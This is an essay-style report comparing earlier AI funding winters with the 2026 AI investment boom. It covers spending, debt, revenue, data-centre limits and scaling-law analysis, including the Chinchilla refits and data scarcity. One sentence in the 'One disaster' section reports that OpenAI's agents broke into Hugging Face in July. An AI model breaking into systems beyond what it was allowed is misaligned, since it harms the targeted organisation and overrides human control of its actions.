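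In the following years many researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and called their work machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems, partly to get funding. Even before the crash, at the 1984 panel, an employee of a large company said that his group was trying to drop the term "AI". Some of the apparent decline in the second winter was therefore only a change of labels. But the bankruptcies and DARPA's cuts were real, so Haigh's kind of objection is weaker against the second winter than against the first.

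### The causes compared

The table lists the causes of each episode. "Few funders" means that one organisation, or a small group acting together, supplied most of the money. "Partly" marks a cause that contributed but was probably not decisive.

| Episode | Technical limit | Overpromising | Few funders | Change of policy | Cheaper substitute | Upkeep cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, US, 1966 | Yes: ambiguous words | Yes | Yes: three agencies | No | Yes: human translators | No |
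| British AI research, 1973 | Yes: combinatorial explosion | Yes | Yes: one council | No | No | No |
| DARPA's cuts, 1969–74 | Partly: rigid speech systems | Yes | Yes: one agency | Yes: Mansfield Amendment | No | No |
| Neural networks, after 1969 | Yes: no way to train several layers | Yes | Partly | No | Partly: symbolic programs | No |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes: workstations | No |
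| Expert systems, to the early 1990s | Yes: brittleness | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strategic Computing, 1987–88 | Partly | Yes | Yes: one agency | Yes: new director | No | No |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes: one ministry | No | Partly: ordinary computers | No |

Overpromising appears in every row, but the table contains only episodes that ended badly, which weakens the evidence that overpromising caused them. People also make extravagant promises about technologies that succeed, so a fair test would compare these episodes with booms that did not collapse. Overpromising probably made the cuts deeper by making modest results look like failures. Harpy, for example, came close to DARPA's written goals but not to what the agency had hoped for. Overpromising cannot by itself explain the timing of the cuts.

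Technical limits recur almost as often, and most of them were real. Methods that worked on small, tidy problems failed as the problems grew, as happened with the 1954 translator, the robots Lighthill criticised and the expert systems. But few of these limits were permanent. Backpropagation made it possible to train networks with several layers, and machine translation eventually became an everyday product. Remedies usually took longer to arrive than funders were willing to wait.

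Dependence on a few funders was the main reason disappointments led to sudden cuts. Where one council or agency supplied most of the money, a single report or a new director could end it. The companies that bought expert systems decided separately and took several years to withdraw. The Lisp machine market was an exception. Its many customers left at almost the same time, because they could all switch to the same cheaper computers.

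Cheaper substitutes, such as human translators and workstations, mattered in more than one decade. Policy changes were decisive only at DARPA. The Mansfield Amendment was unique because it was a law about military research in general and would have hurt AI laboratories even if their work had been going well. Only for expert systems was the work of maintaining them a main cause, because people had to write and revise their knowledge by hand.

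## Whether today's funding and construction could stop

Companies spent about $1 billion on AI in 1985, during the expert-systems boom, or roughly $3 billion in today's prices. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips) for the year, 77% more than in 2025. By the end of October their plans came to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but the present boom is still over a hundred times the size of the earlier one.

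The size of a boom is weak evidence of how secure it is. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the main American AI conference, compares the expert-systems boom with the one in language models and describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did after the late-1990s boom crashed. Which of these is most likely now depends largely on whether the causes of the old winters are present again.

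### Who pays

AI funding today comes from a small group, as it did before earlier sudden cuts. But the group's largest members have profitable businesses in advertising, shopping and software, and no single official can overrule them all. Stanford HAI also lists other sources of money. Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, plans to invest $100–500 billion in American data centres by 2029. A Chinese state plan is worth $138 billion and does not depend on American share prices.

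Until recently, the four companies could pay for everything out of their income. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $401.7 billion in cash and they invested $257.4 billion, leaving $144.3 billion. In the same months of 2026, they brought in $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion, leaving $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

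These companies have cash reserves, so a surplus near zero is not an emergency. But their investment grew by 93% while their operating cash grew by 24%. If that continues, lenders and shareholders will have to supply the difference, and they can refuse. The Financial Times calculated that in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over (reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% the day after its results, while Microsoft's hardly moved.

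Borrowing has grown quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and cover about 86% of it themselves, leaving a shortfall of about $163 billion.

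Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. If the companies pay 6% on their $618 billion of debt, interest would be about $37 billion a year, less than 4% of the roughly $1,000 billion in operating cash that the Bank of America figures imply. The largest companies could afford that. Oracle and the firms that only rent out computing power have much less income to cover interest, so they would probably be the first to lose access to loans.

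### Circular deals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, warned on 4 December about arrangements in which "AI firms invest in, lend to, and buy from one another", as Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* reports. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker would then report $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

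If the laboratory later earns enough from its own customers, the deal will only have made construction happen sooner. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses its investment and a major customer at the same time. Meta's plan to sell $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which make AI chips, is somewhat similar, though Meta has a large advertising income it can use to repay investors.

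Circular deals therefore weaken the protection that many funders would otherwise give, because one large failure could hurt several companies that look like separate sources of money. It already costs more to insure against default by the big American AI companies than by other borrowers with good credit ratings, according to OECD findings reported by the newspaper Al Bayan.

### Whether the products earn money

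Few expert systems repaid their cost. Senator gives one reason that had little to do with technical failure, which is that they often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up a small part of a doctor's day, for instance. If it takes 10%, a program that does it instantly raises the number of patients the doctor can see by at most

1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11

or 11%, however good the program is.

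Something similar may be limiting the profits of AI's customers now. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This measure is crude, because a company whose gain rose from 1% to 5% of profit would count the same in both years. But the OECD's data also suggest that use is shallow. In most of the countries it studied, 60–75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, while fewer than 10% use it for work every day. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", having found no sign of its economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns.

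The companies that sell AI are doing better than their customers. About 53% of the world's population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet spread, according to Stanford HAI. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record sum of over $100 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. It must now publish audited accounts, which will settle some of the doubts about such figures.

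OpenAI's position is less clear. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. On 4 December The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though the reports may define revenue differently, and neither figure is audited. The Journal blamed much of the slowdown on the weak debut of GPT-6.2, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI replied that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing fast.

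OpenAI has also committed itself to buying about $750 billion worth of computing capacity by the end of the decade, CzechCrunch reports. If its revenue starts at $50 billion and grows by 60% a year, its total for 2027 to 2030 will be

50 × (1.6 + 1.6² + 1.6³ + 1.6⁴) ≈ $740 billion

So even 60% annual growth would barely cover the computing commitments, leaving nothing for staff or other costs. OpenAI can renegotiate contracts or raise more money, but investors have become harder to persuade. The company is now seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first hoping for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The $20 billion would pay for less than six weeks of its computing commitments at their average rate.

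A stall at OpenAI does not necessarily mean that demand for AI has stalled, since some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* similarly argues that slower growth at one large customer does not automatically reduce chip orders across the industry. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the third quarter and Microsoft's Azure by 48%. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet. But AI laboratories are among the biggest cloud customers and pay partly with investors' money, so cloud sales are weaker evidence of lasting demand than sales to hospitals or banks would be.

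### Cheaper substitutes and the cost of upkeep

Today's AI chips are harder to overtake than Lisp machines were. Senator points out that Lisp machines sold in small quantities, mostly to research laboratories, while some of the world's richest companies make today's chips and have built them into ordinary computing infrastructure. Google's own AI chips could take sales from Nvidia, but the money would stay within the AI industry.

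Cheaper models are a more serious threat to revenue. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese developer, rose by almost 50% in early December after reviewers praised its new model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices on some of theirs. If a company halves its price, customers must buy twice as much to keep its revenue the same. In 1966 human translators were the cheaper substitute for machine translation, so money left the field, but the substitute for an expensive model today is another AI system. Competition could therefore make the most expensive models a bad investment even as more people use AI.

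The upkeep of expert systems consisted mostly of people revising rules. Today a large part of it is replacing equipment. Alphabet told investors in October that servers and networking made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally last six years, while data centres last between seven and 40 years. If the same division applied to all $725 billion, and buildings lasted 20 years on average, one year's investment would lose value at a rate of

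(0.65 × 725) / 6 + (0.35 × 725) / 20 ≈ $91 billion a year

The companies have to earn that much extra each year, on top of the cost of electricity and staff, before they make any profit on what they bought in 2026. If better chips made the servers worthless after three years, the figure would be about $170 billion. The investments of 2025 and 2027 add their own costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in over $100 billion a year and have large costs themselves, so AI sales will have to grow a great deal to justify the construction. Some of the return will instead come from better advertising and search, where it is hard to trace to AI.

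### Why spending can't keep growing at this rate

If capital expenditure grew by 77% a year for three more years, the four companies would spend

$725 billion × 1.77³ ≈ $4.0 trillion

in 2029. The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year. The OECD expects it to grow by 2.4% in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. With inflation added, growth of about 5% a year would bring output to some $37 trillion in 2029. The four companies' spending would rise from 2.3% of American output to 11%. All American businesses together now invest about 14% of output, in everything from factories to software. Some of the four companies' spending goes abroad, but that changes the picture only slightly.

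The growth rate must therefore fall, probably soon. If the companies' spending rose to 5% of output by 2029, it would reach about $1.85 trillion, growing 37% a year. If it stayed at 2.3% of output, it could grow only as fast as the economy, about 5% a year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, a 38% increase. Bank of America's upper figure would be a 60% increase.

Growth of 37% is still very fast. If computation per dollar also rises by 40% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the computing power that the companies buy would nearly double from one year to the next. How such a slowdown would affect the models depends on how steeply returns to scaling fall. The financial effects could be more abrupt. A chipmaker that has borrowed to build factories for growth of 77% may be in trouble at 37%, even though its sales are still rising.

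### Power, memory chips and building sites

Supply delays can also limit spending. Microsoft had the money and the customers, but in October it lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

A large AI data centre can use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Before connecting a data centre to the grid, the electricity company has to check whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. A developer can put up a data centre in about two years, but a long transmission line may take a decade. Some developers therefore generate power on site, usually with gas turbines, but turbine makers also have long waiting lists.

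Memory is another bottleneck. To produce each token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory, and ordinary memory can't supply them as fast as the chip can process them. AI chips therefore use stacks of faster memory placed beside the processor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least four chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each to run. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this fast memory, and a new factory takes years to build, so in the short run more spending mostly raises the price of memory instead of increasing the supply.

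Local opposition has become another obstacle. On 3 November, voters in ten American states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters on these measures rejected data-centre development, and quotes an organiser in Florida who found that people nearly always mentioned their electricity bills. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

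The effect on construction has been small so far. Many of the measures are limited. Some last only 180 days, and others apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans nationwide had delayed only three developments by early November. The three had a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that developers expected to open by 2027.

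New bans will matter more for sites that companies haven't chosen yet, so most of their effect should come after 2027. Developers can go to other towns or countries, but an August poll by the news site Heatmap found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. Moving would become much harder if whole states adopted the local rules.

Shortages of electricity, memory and land are reasons to expect slower growth in computing power, which could contribute to a plateau. They also make a financial crash somewhat less likely. Companies can't overbuild as much when they can't get permits, and owners of finished data centres face less competition and can charge higher rents.

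### How a crash would reach research

Some share prices have already fallen sharply. CzechCrunch reports that the Nasdaq share index had its worst November since 2008 and that Nvidia lost 25.5% of its value that month. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%. Nvidia's fall is hard to interpret because the company was also facing an inquiry into chip smuggling and its chief executive had briefly resigned.

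A fall in share prices hurts AI companies later, when they need to raise money. It doesn't take cash from them directly, because when one investor sells Nvidia shares to another, Nvidia has as much cash as before. But at a lower valuation, a laboratory must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and lenders demand higher interest. A firm that rents out computing power may then be unable to refinance its loans. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest such firms, fell about 11% on 4 December, more than the chipmakers' shares did. If such firms go bankrupt or cancel orders, chip sales fall, and losses may spread to banks and private lenders.

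The OECD has modelled a market crash combined with high energy prices, though not as its main forecast. Together they would reduce global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. Technology and chip companies make up 31% of the American stock market's value, according to Dagens PS's *Se upp i globalfonderna*, so a crash would also hurt pension funds and university endowments, which directly fund some academic research.

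If investors stopped funding a laboratory that depends on them, its research would shrink more than its business as a whole. For example, a laboratory might earn $50 billion a year and spend $30 billion on running its models for customers, $10 billion on staff and sales, and $40 billion on research (training and experiments), with investors covering the $30 billion loss. If they stopped while sales held steady, the laboratory would have to save $30 billion a year. It couldn't cut much from running its models or from staff and sales without losing customers, so nearly all of the saving would come from research, which would fall by about three-quarters.

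Alphabet and Meta could use advertising income to protect their laboratories for longer. Academic groups and young companies with no product would be more exposed, including many that work on robots or alternatives to language models. The concentration of research on one technique adds to the risk. Senator counted 264 papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, up from one in 2022. If sponsors turned against language models, many researchers would have to change subject or at least retitle their work, as their predecessors did in the 1990s.

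Much would survive, however. Anyone who has downloaded an open model could keep using it, published methods would remain available, and the chips would still work. If a bankrupt company sold a $10 billion data centre for $3 billion, the new owner could charge much lower rents and still make a profit, which would help universities and small companies that are short of computing power. Telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and internet businesses later benefited from the cheap capacity. But chips age much faster than fibre, so this relief would last a few years at most.

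Products that save customers more than they cost would also survive, probably including programming assistants. Even expert systems survived in other software, as Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their products. AI has many more paying customers today than it had before the crash of 1987, so I expect a crash now would bring a deep cut in research on the largest models rather than a general loss of interest in AI.

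### One disaster

An accident could also stop funding. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the AI100 panel, warned in The Guardian in February 2026 that commercial pressure to release poorly tested AI had made a "Hindenburg-style" disaster a real risk. The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship, burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, and public confidence in airships never recovered. The AI equivalents Wooldridge imagined included a deadly software update to self-driving cars and an AI-powered attack that grounds the world's airlines. Senator similarly fears that competition between companies could lead to a disaster with great loss of money or life, followed by overly broad regulation and a loss of funding for research as well as products.

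The direct cost of such an event could be small compared with investment in AI. The OECD estimated that AI-related disruptions in the United States, from failures of business software to cyberattacks on infrastructure, could cost $11–85 billion, according to the newspaper Okaz. Even the higher figure is less than 0.3% of a year's American output. A disaster would therefore have to reduce funding mainly through fear and new laws.

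Airships were also unusually vulnerable because travellers lost little by switching to aeroplanes, which were improving quickly and could carry passengers across the Atlantic by 1939. Companies that now rely on AI to write software have no comparable alternative. The incidents of 2026 give some further evidence that funding could continue after a disaster, since Anthropic raised a record sum in November even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But nobody died in that attack, so it is a poor guide to how the public would react to a disaster that killed many people. Voters who already dislike data centres might then support much stricter limits, and already nervous lenders would have another reason to refuse new loans.

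## When returns to scaling diminish

Even if investors keep paying for more computing power, how much models improve will depend on how quickly their error falls with scale. Scaling laws let researchers estimate that rate from many small training runs before paying for a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

### The formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known formula of this kind. Working at DeepMind, they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They modelled the loss as

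L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss. It would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can tell from "My sister's name is" which name comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
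- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The best fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The reducible loss is the sum of the formula's last two terms.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives

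1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Most of the reducible loss came from too little data. The team therefore trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute but only 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended using most new compute to train larger models, with a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the difference to OpenAI's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

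### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of C operations fixes the product of N and D. A developer who makes the model 1% larger then has to train it on 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by about α% and raises the data term by about β%. The best split is the one at which the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same proportion as the budget grows. For that to happen, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either of these back into the formula gives

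reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

These numbers come from a faulty fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got different values. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the reason: their program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped searching too early. The original paper's margins of error were a warning sign, because margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs.

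| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss that ten times the compute removes | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 90 times | 49 times |

The correction makes scaling look more efficient, but it also raises the estimate of irreducible loss, the part that scaling cannot remove. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 with the new values, down from 0.25 with the old ones, so further scaling has less loss left to remove. The new exponents are also uncertain. If both were off by one standard error in the same direction, halving the reducible loss would take between 40 and 61 times the compute.

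*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identified three ways to count the parameters of the original Chinchilla models, with counts that differ by up to 15.2%. The choice of count hardly changed the fitted values or the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. An error that grew or shrank steadily with model size would have had a larger effect.

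The shape of the formula is also uncertain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, its errors in predicting the performance of bigger models were about a third as large as the standard formula's, but the two were almost equally accurate on the furthest extrapolations.

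The most important predictions are for training runs far larger than the experiments behind the formula. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took several thousand times the compute of the largest fixed-budget experiments in the DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues. They had already noticed that their curve of best results bends slightly, so projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how returns diminish, but a poor way to predict the loss of a particular model in 2027.

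### Why another estimate is 1,024 times

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) are much more pessimistic in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They write the loss as L = A/N^α, where N can be data, parameters or compute, and note that α is typically between 0.05 and 0.10. Halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources if α is 0.10, and about a million times if it is 0.05. They call this unsustainable, above all because of the energy required.

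But their formula has no irreducible term, so it describes the total loss. By the corrected fit, Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would remove about 0.05, which is a third of the reducible loss but less than 3% of the total. No amount of compute could halve the total loss to about 0.99, because 1.82 of it is irreducible. The figures of 49 and 1,024 therefore aren't directly comparable, since the first is for halving the reducible loss and the second is for halving the total.

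Succi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They call the irreducible loss a "pedestal" and calculate that even if it were only 1% of the loss at the smallest scale, it would make up most of the loss once the inputs had grown about a millionfold. From then on, the total would fall very slowly, however quickly the rest shrank. The arithmetic is correct, but it mainly shows that total loss is a bad measure of progress, because even a perfect model would still have the irreducible part, just as the best possible forecaster of coin tosses is still wrong half the time.

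They also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. Suppose a model approximates a smooth function of d variables by dividing the space into cells. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, and the error falls by a factor of 16 if the approximation within each cell is linear. The exponent is then 4/d. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. If that exponent applied to the reducible loss, each halving of the loss would take about 34 million times the resources. But the fitted exponents for the reducible loss are near 0.35, which would imply only about 11 variables under the same theory.

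A weakness of the reply to Succi and colleagues is that nobody has measured the floor directly. Researchers infer it from the curve, and the two fits above give 1.69 and 1.82. If the true floor were much lower, more of the loss would be reducible, but that reducible part would have to fall more slowly to match the same data.

### Why steady gains need exponential growth

Even with the more favourable exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the original compute. Halving it a second time takes about 2,400 times the original compute, and a third time takes well over 100,000 times. The reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year only if effective compute grows by a constant factor each year.

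Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold. With the original exponent, the reducible loss left after a year is

15^(−0.154) ≈ 0.66

of what it was, a fall of about 34%. If training compute grows only 1.4 times a year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold:

4.2^(−0.154) ≈ 0.80

The reducible loss then falls by about 20% a year. These growth rates are illustrative, and the 1.4 is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for better chips alone. With the corrected exponent, the two results rise to about 38% and 23%.

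Even when reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year, the absolute reduction shrinks. At 34% a year, an initial 100 units of reducible loss would fall by 34 units in the first year, 22 in the second and 15 in the third.

The threefold gain from algorithms is the most disputed of these numbers. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a margin of error from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek.

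Hans Gundlach, who co-wrote the paper on meek models, later tried with other colleagues to trace the sources of the gains. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. The team's tests of individual innovations in small models, together with results from other papers, accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the network design that language models now use. Its advantage over the previous design grows with compute, so most of it doesn't show up in small experiments.

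If other algorithmic gains also depend on scale, they will shrink when compute grows more slowly, and the 20% figure is too optimistic. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold and compute grew 1.4-fold each year, effective compute would grow 2.1-fold and the reducible loss would fall by about 11% each year.

### How much text is left

Compute is only useful with enough data. If model size and training text grow in proportion, five times as much compute requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that good English text would run out by 2024, given the trend towards ever larger models. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

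A rough calculation gives similar dates. Meta trained Llama-3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets grew 2.2-fold a year from that size, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in the second half of 2026, 300 trillion around the start of 2028 and 1,000 trillion in 2029. A slowdown in spending would postpone the shortage of data. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, training sets would have to grow by only about 18% a year and would take about 18 years to reach 300 trillion tokens.

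LeCun puts nearly all public text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. Much of the difference probably depends on how strictly one filters out duplicates, advertising and other low-quality text. If the lower figure is right, the shortage has already begun.

In the formula, a data shortage means that D stops growing, so the data term stops shrinking. By the corrected fit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, of which 0.082 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited training data. With no more data, even an infinitely large model could remove only the 0.082, just over half of the reducible loss.

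The last part of a dataset usually adds the least. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) found that training on about 30% of their news articles gave about 90% of the accuracy they got with the full set. But their model had only 2.4 million trainable parameters, which left it little capacity to use the rest. A larger model would probably gain more.

### Repeating the same text

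Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out what this is worth. They describe the result as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, which they estimated at 15.4, sets how quickly the value of repetition fades. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. This gives:

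4 passes (R = 3): D′ ≈ 3.7 × U
40 passes (R = 39): D′ ≈ 15.2 × U
Unlimited passes: D′ ≈ 16.4 × U

Training on the same text four times is therefore nearly as good as having four times as much text, but 40 passes give less than 40% of the value of 40 times as much. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Replacing up to half of the text with computer code did not hurt performance on language tasks. The team concluded that doubling the data by adding code and then repeating it four times should be about as good as having eight times as much data.

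The formula is too optimistic about repeated data. In the formula, repetition is useless at worst, but the loss of some models trained on data repeated 44 times started to rise during training.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this more directly by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts that this would take about 25 passes.

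Chai and Xiong also found that with a fixed supply of text, more compute eventually makes the model worse. With 500 million different tokens, they predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes. By the same fit, about 20 million parameters would be best for a single pass. Repetition therefore lets a developer use about

(164 / 20) × 5.3 ≈ 43

times as much compute before the loss starts to rise. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a little more than two years of growth. It is a rough guide at best, since the models in their main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, and nobody has published a similar test with trillions of tokens.

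The order of the text matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the loss was sometimes much higher than when they spread the repeats out, even though the model trained on every token equally often.

Different training methods may get more out of the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares standard models, which always predict the next word, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. Each pass hides different words, so the model gets a new exercise from the same passage every time. The claimed advantage of diffusion models applies when data is scarce and compute is plentiful, a situation large developers may soon be in.

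### Synthetic text

Models can also write new training text, but this text helps only if it contains something the next model could not easily learn from the original human text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that when they trained each model on the output of the previous one, rare words and facts gradually disappeared. Other researchers found that keeping the human text in the training data largely prevents this.

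Rewriting existing text seems more promising. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested this in 2025 for its model Kimi K2. Training on the original text ten times gave a score of about 24% on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave about 29%. The rewrites added no new facts, but the variety apparently helped the model learn the existing ones.

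In mathematics and programming, synthetic text can add information because a program can discard the wrong answers. A shortage of text may therefore slow progress in other subjects but hardly affect these two. OpenAI's pre-training figures fit this pattern but can't confirm it, since they cover only code.

### Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in ability?

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a calculation. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on those tokens. If it learns to calculate and raises the probability to 90%, its loss on them falls to 0.11. But its average loss over all tokens falls by only

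(2.30 − 0.11) / 1,000 ≈ 0.002

The model has gone from nearly useless to fairly reliable at arithmetic, while its average loss has barely changed. Similarly, Chinchilla gained more than seven points on MMLU with a predicted fall in loss of about 0.06, or 3%.

A small fall in loss can also mean very little, for instance if the model has only become better at predicting the wording of legal notices. These cases look the same in the formula.

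*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) attempts to relate compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Shukla's curve rises by about 12 percentage points for a tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, by about 3 points at 10²⁶ and by less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. He concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to AGI.

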